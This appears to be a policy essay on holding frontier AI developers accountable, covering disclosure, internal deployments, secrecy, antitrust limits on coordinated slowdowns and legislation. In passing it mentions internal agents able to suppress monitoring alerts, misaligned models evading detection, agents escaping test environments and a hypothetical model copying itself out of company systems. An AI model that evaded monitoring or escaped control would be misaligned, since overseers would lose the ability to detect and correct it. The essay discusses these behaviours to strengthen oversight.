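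Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own planning than for outsiders trying to hold them to account. California's SB 53 could change this by making developers liable to fines for violating their own frameworks. But it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to violate. The EU's code of practice handles this better by specifying what a framework must contain.

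### Cards, filings, assessments and delays

A system card reports tests that a developer has already run, so it is harder to make vague than a promise about the future. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the released model, and they soon notice if the developer publishes no card. But they can't tell which tests the developer left out. Rosenstock thinks the amount of published data might be a crude sign of good intentions, but also that people can learn less from too much information than from the right selection.

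Under US Rule 10b-5, investors can sue over misleading statements in securities filings and, in some circumstances, over withheld information that would affect the share price. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) models managers who receive news at random times between compulsory reports. It finds that stronger penalties can make them disclose more, whereas Dye found the opposite in an earlier model. Penalties may help bring out a hidden incident large enough to move the share price, but they do less to make a list of general risks, like the one in Anthropic's offering document, more informative.

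Outside assessments are the hardest of the five to fake, as long as the evaluator chooses what to examine and can say what the developer removed. They can also let readers compare developers assessed by the same evaluator, which no set of system cards allows. In 2026 METR published the first risk report to cover several companies' internal use of AI, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it use the strongest models they had in-house. Assessments can reduce risk even when they don't distinguish safer developers from less safe ones. British and American government testers, for example, found ways around OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

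A delayed release is hard for outsiders to interpret because they seldom know how ready the model was, and so how much money the delay cost. A careful developer may lose a lot by delaying a finished model over a safety problem, but a careless one can give the same explanation for delaying a model that is too slow or too expensive to sell, and lose almost nothing. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay in November 2026, so investors may not have seen it as a sacrifice. A delay is still useful, whatever its motive, if it gives safety staff time to repair something.

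### Models that developers use internally

Outsiders know least about the models developers use for their own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 and the EU code require some reporting on internal use but don't specify what it should contain. The paper proposes questions under four headings and considers what a developer might fear from answering them.

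| Heading | What developers should disclose | Main fear | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and their share of computing power | Rivals learn the company's plans or speed up their own | Publish rounded figures, or publish after a delay |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work people review | Rivals copy working methods, and officials object | Publish summaries and give details to evaluators |
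| Safety measures | How the company monitors models, and how it has tested the monitoring | Attackers or the models themselves learn how to evade it | Share the sensitive parts through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the company responds to alarming behaviour | Publicity about weak procedures | Agree to keep some reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They prefer separate reports to a section in a system card, because a model can do risky work inside a company for months without leading to a new product.

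If a developer won't answer everything, outsiders could start with four questions. What alarming behaviour does it watch for, and how will it respond? In which areas are its internal models well ahead of its public ones? What safety measures apply to those internal models? What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review? The last answer is probably the hardest to fake, because it is a number that an evaluator could check against company records. By contrast, a developer could answer the question about safety measures with several pages of reassuring prose.

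Past incidents aren't among the four, though Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere that disclosing them would help. The Hugging Face breach gives an advocate good reason to add them. Charnock and colleagues also concede that outsiders can't easily verify the reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later, but this assumes that someone eventually obtains evidence that contradicts the record.

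### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A full description of how a company monitors its agents would help an attacker avoid detection, and might help a misaligned model do the same. The risk from models is plausible, since OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company could suppress alerts. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed it would let anyone use the model for what those safeguards were meant to prevent.

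Charnock and colleagues accept that trade secrets matter too. The share of computing power that a company gives to internal research can reveal its strategy, and details of a new model can reveal a training run long before release. A rival that sees a sudden shift towards automated research may hurry to match it, so openness could make the race more dangerous.

These costs can reverse the separating condition. Suppose the careful developer has the better monitoring system and therefore more to lose by describing it. Publication costs it $70m, but costs a careless rival with nothing worth copying only $50m. Any reward large enough to persuade the careful developer to publish would then persuade the careless one too. A reward of $60m would persuade only the careless developer, so an outsider who treated publication as a sign of safety would trust the careless developer over the careful one.

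Confidential disclosure can make the signal more informative. If the careful developer can show its system to an evaluator or regulator who keeps the details private, its cost might fall to $20m. The careless developer's cost would stay near $50m, because most of it comes from fixing the problems the evaluator would find. The public then has to trust the evaluator, and learns less about why the evaluator reached its conclusion.

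A careless developer can cite security and trade secrets just as easily as a careful one, so outsiders should ask who else may see the material before accepting either reason. A company that refuses to publish its monitoring rules but shows them to a qualified evaluator is probably protecting the rules. A company that also refuses to show them to the evaluator may distrust the evaluator's security, or may be protecting itself from the findings. Once a developer has fixed a flaw and replaced the model, publishing the flaw helps attackers much less but can be just as embarrassing, so a refusal to publish at that point is more likely to be self-protection.

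## Which governance strategies each view makes feasible

An outsider who finds a developer's evidence alarming, or its reasons for secrecy unconvincing, will want something to change. Proposals for AI governance range from voluntary promises to treaties, and all of them depend on somebody being able to make developers comply. Even a well-designed plan that relies on insurers will fail if developers can do without insurance.

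The table covers six common strategies and the actor each relies on.

| Strategy | Actor it relies on | Signal it needs | How it fails if the actor lacks leverage | View that makes it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Campaigners, staff and customers who punish broken promises | A precise promise, and evidence of whether the developer kept it | The developer rewrites the promise | Public campaigns can win commitments |
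| Independent audits | Evaluators, or a regulator that backs them | Logs, models and staff interviews, with redactions marked | The developer narrows the audit or picks a lenient evaluator | Evaluators can bargain for access, or governments can require it |
| Liability with insurance | Courts and insurers | Records that trace a loss to one developer | The developer pays small claims itself and could never pay the largest | Governments can make insurance compulsory |
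| Purchasing conditions | Large customers, including governments | A report that buyers can compare across developers | The developer sells to less demanding customers | Customers can set terms |
| Coordinated slowdown | Rival developers, and a government that permits and enforces the agreement | Proof that every rival has slowed down | One developer keeps training in secret | Governments hold the decisive leverage |
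| International verification | Governments that control their own developers and admit foreign inspectors | Inspection records from data centres | A government turns the inspectors away | Several governments each hold decisive leverage at home |

If the sceptics are right, developers will keep making voluntary commitments, which require little of them, and the other five strategies will mostly not be put into practice.

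Purchasing conditions need the fewest people to agree, because one hospital can refuse to buy a model without waiting for anyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues think buyers have a selfish reason to be strict. A bank can use AI to approve loans only as fast as it can defend the decisions to its regulator, so a developer that can show who checked its system should sell more. But they concede that if buyers don't ask, the first developer to improve its governance pays for the improvement and gets nothing in return.

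International verification needs the most agreement. Dario Amodei proposed it in September 2026 as the last of three steps, after embedded evaluators and coordination among companies in democracies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, calls it the most distant and speculative of the three. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, but inspectors can count missiles, and a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one from the outside. A government that can't get an honest incident log from its own developers can also give other governments little assurance about them.

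### Three rungs, from publication to law

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues arrange their proposals on three rungs, according to who has to agree:

- Publication: one company acts alone. It names the people who can stop a training run or a release, and records who challenged important decisions. It also publishes how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.
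- Contract: a company gives an outside supervisor authority to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a test environment.
- Law: a government imposes these arrangements on companies that would never have signed a contract.

For now, they ask only for publication. Publication reveals how a company makes decisions rather than how its models work, so rivals learn little from it, and the company doesn't have to slow down. To count as an answer, a company's statement must include details that a press office would find harder to fake than a page of principles: a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has.

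The contract would go further than the embedded evaluators' agreements of autumn 2026, which let evaluators report problems but not stop work. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, and the company couldn't dismiss whoever had the authority to stop work. The limits on training and release would take effect only once enough developers had signed, so that none had to slow down alone.

But a developer might break the contract when the supervisor used that authority. If obeying a stop order would cost $3bn and ignoring it would bring a $500m penalty, a developer that cared only about money would ignore it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company could also withdraw or move the work abroad, which is why they want a law eventually. Even a law works only if officials use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it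 never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, which gives readers a reason to examine their case for decision records carefully.

### The fifty older mechanisms

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for starting with one company. They compiled 50 older mechanisms for checking power, including football referees, quarantine and the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, and say that almost all of them began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They tagged each mechanism by which of three questions it addresses: who inside an organisation can say no, who outside checks the decision, and whether checking can keep up with building.

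The tags record what each mechanism does, not how it began, so they can't support this claim. Some entries are evidence against it. Missile inspections required a treaty between two superpowers, and car recalls, according to the paper, began with a 1966 US statute. A legislature acting first is also a poor precedent for a company acting first, because a legislature can bind everyone else.

The list probably selects for success too. Rosenbacke and colleagues ranked the mechanisms by how well known they are, and a rule has usually lasted a long time before most people have heard of it. They do include failures, such as Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, but auditing itself survived that scandal. A rule that one company adopted, no rival copied and everyone forgot would not be on the list. The list would look the same whether 50 of 100 such rules had spread or 50 of 5,000, but starting small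 would be a good bet only in the first case. A fairer test would take every company in an industry that volunteered its accident records, say, and count how often a contract or law followed. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the examples illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI.

The best precedent for industry self-regulation is the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with each other before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the findings, and suspended or expelled it if it failed the examination. Statutory regulation later replaced this system. Banks had good reason to submit, because an expelled bank lost a convenient way to settle payments and its customers might panic. AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but a developer that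 left it could go on selling models.

### What competition law lets developers agree to

US competition law limits how far developers can coordinate. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Holland & Knight warn that a safety argument is unlikely to save a slowdown that a court classes as a bare limit on output. Courts would treat an agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from such a slowdown.

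Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed:

| Version | What developers do | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself to pause after a model fails a danger test | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | High, because a court may see a limit on output |
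| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor and pauses when it reports a failure at any of them | Substantial, though objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| Legal requirement | They pause because the law tells them to | None for obeying it |

A voluntary pause is safe in law but gives a developer no assurance that its rivals will pause as well.

On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint is based on public statements, with Amodei's essay treated as the offer and other executives' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the risk.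 They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In November a federal judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural and gives little indication of who will win.

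AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add such an exemption to a defence bill. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect big companies from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

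Other lawyers think the companies don't need an exemption. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are already lawful. Debate on the question was still continuing in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in mid-November.

Developers could probably share evidence such as incident reports with much less legal risk than they would run by agreeing to slow down or pause. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes their statement as a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but notes that it may not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

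Cooperation on safety can also hold standards down. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1bn after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. AI companies could likewise treat a shared safety standard as a maximum.

Any exemption should therefore be narrow. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests letting developers agree to pause over specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review. Congress could also require something in return for the exemption, such as publishing incident logs. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a similar exchange, in which developers earn legal protection by regularly releasing models that anyone can download. In the concession condition,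 offering the exemption would add to B, the benefit of agreeing, and developers that wanted it badly might hand over evidence without any threat.

### Cheating and the lack of joint plans

A lawful agreement to slow down could still collapse. Suppose two developers each earn $8bn a year if both slow down, but only $6bn if both race, because racing causes costly accidents. If only one races, it earns $10bn and the other earns $3bn. Each developer earns more by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both slowed down than if both raced.

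A developer that expects its rival to keep an agreement to slow down gains $2bn by cheating. If it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $4bn to deter it, so SB 53's maximum of $1m per violation is far too small. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection to 80%, a penalty just above $2.5bn would be enough. A slowdown therefore needs both evaluators who can see the training runs and someone who can impose a very large penalty.

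Developers that wanted to act together might also not know what to do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and say little about how developers, cloud companies and governments should respond together if prevention fails. For example, nobody has agreed who would shut down which computers, or who would decide that the danger had passed, if a model copied itself out of a company's systems but could not improve itself.

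Mengesha describes preparation as a public good, so it has the same free-rider problem as a campaign. One company pays for staff and standby equipment, but everyone benefits. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, players stopped contributing enough when they didn't know how much it would take to avoid a catastrophe, even though they all preferred to avoid it. Developers also disagree about where the dangerous threshold lies, and they can't see how their rivals would respond to crossing it.

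Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each say what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. Such a plan might have helped in the July 2026 breach, four months after Mengesha's paper, by requiring every developer that was testing hacking agents to check its own logs within a day of Hugging Face's announcement.

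The registry needs less leverage than a slowdown because companies would reveal their plans, not stop work. But a company could file a plan it didn't intend to follow. Mengesha suggests that companies put up a bond and forfeit it if they fail to act, or that regulators treat those with good plans more leniently. Both ideas need a public authority that developers can't ignore. The authority would also have to restrict access to the plans, because rivals could use them to learn when a competitor would pause.

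### From an incident report to a law

The six strategies can support one another. Suppose a developer reports that its agents escaped from test environments 12 times in a year. Several customers and a state attorney general then ask for an independent audit of its logs. The audit would cost the developer $40m, including the likely damage to its reputation. The developer would have refused before the report, but it agrees if the report raises the expected loss from refusing to $50m, as a new law did in the first example.

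The auditor finds 20 more escapes and learns that the company deletes most logs after 30 days. Legislators now know that the voluntary report left out more than half of the known escapes, so they pass a law that requires developers to keep logs for two years and show them to registered auditors.

The next auditor doesn't need an invitation from the developer. If the developer refuses to hand over its logs, the auditor can go to a regulator, who can go to court. This gives the auditor a better fallback than its predecessor had, so it can also bargain harder for things the law doesn't cover, such as private interviews with staff.

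Events since July 2026 have only partly followed this sequence. OpenAI's disclosure led to the investigation by METR and Redwood, but sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act before the investigators had reported. The findings can't have prompted the bill, though they may help its supporters argue for it.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October shows how a law could strengthen evaluators. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review developers regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain disasters would have to report it within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators, but payment could not depend on the result. Evaluators could then much more easily refuse a developer's request to keep quiet, because agreeing would break the law.

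### Where the sequence can stop

A developer can end the sequence at the start by publishing nothing, and may be more likely to do so if a rival has just been sued over its disclosures. It can also allow an audit but redact the most useful findings, which leaves legislators with conclusions they can't explain or defend. An evaluator could show the full findings to a congressional committee in confidence, but only if its contract allows this or the committee issues a subpoena. If public attention fades before a vote, even a complete audit may not produce a law.

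A weak voluntary measure can also displace a stronger law. Suppose Congress has a 40% chance of passing a law that would reduce the yearly chance of a serious escape by 5 percentage points, for an expected reduction of 2 points. Developers then offer a pledge that would reduce the chance by 0.5 points but add nothing if the law passed. If enough members of Congress decide because of the pledge that the problem is under control, the law's chance of passing may fall to 20%. The expected reduction would then be only 1.4 points, even though developers keep the pledge and it works. In this example, the pledge makes the expected reduction smaller if it lowers the law's chance of passing below one-third.

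The White House Accord could have this effect if members of Congress treat it as a reason to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the same danger in their own proposal, because they expect markets to take published answers as a sign that someone has dealt with the problem.

A weaker law can displace a stronger one in the same way. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On X, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

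The draft would also narrow the government's power to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and other federal agencies would be barred from suspending models. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company can reasonably want a judge to review an order like that, but the high threshold might also prevent a suspension over an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

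Legislators could prevent much of this displacement by making the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed. Advocates who accept a voluntary pledge in the meantime could ask for an expiry date, after which the developer would have to renew the pledge in public or explain why it did not.
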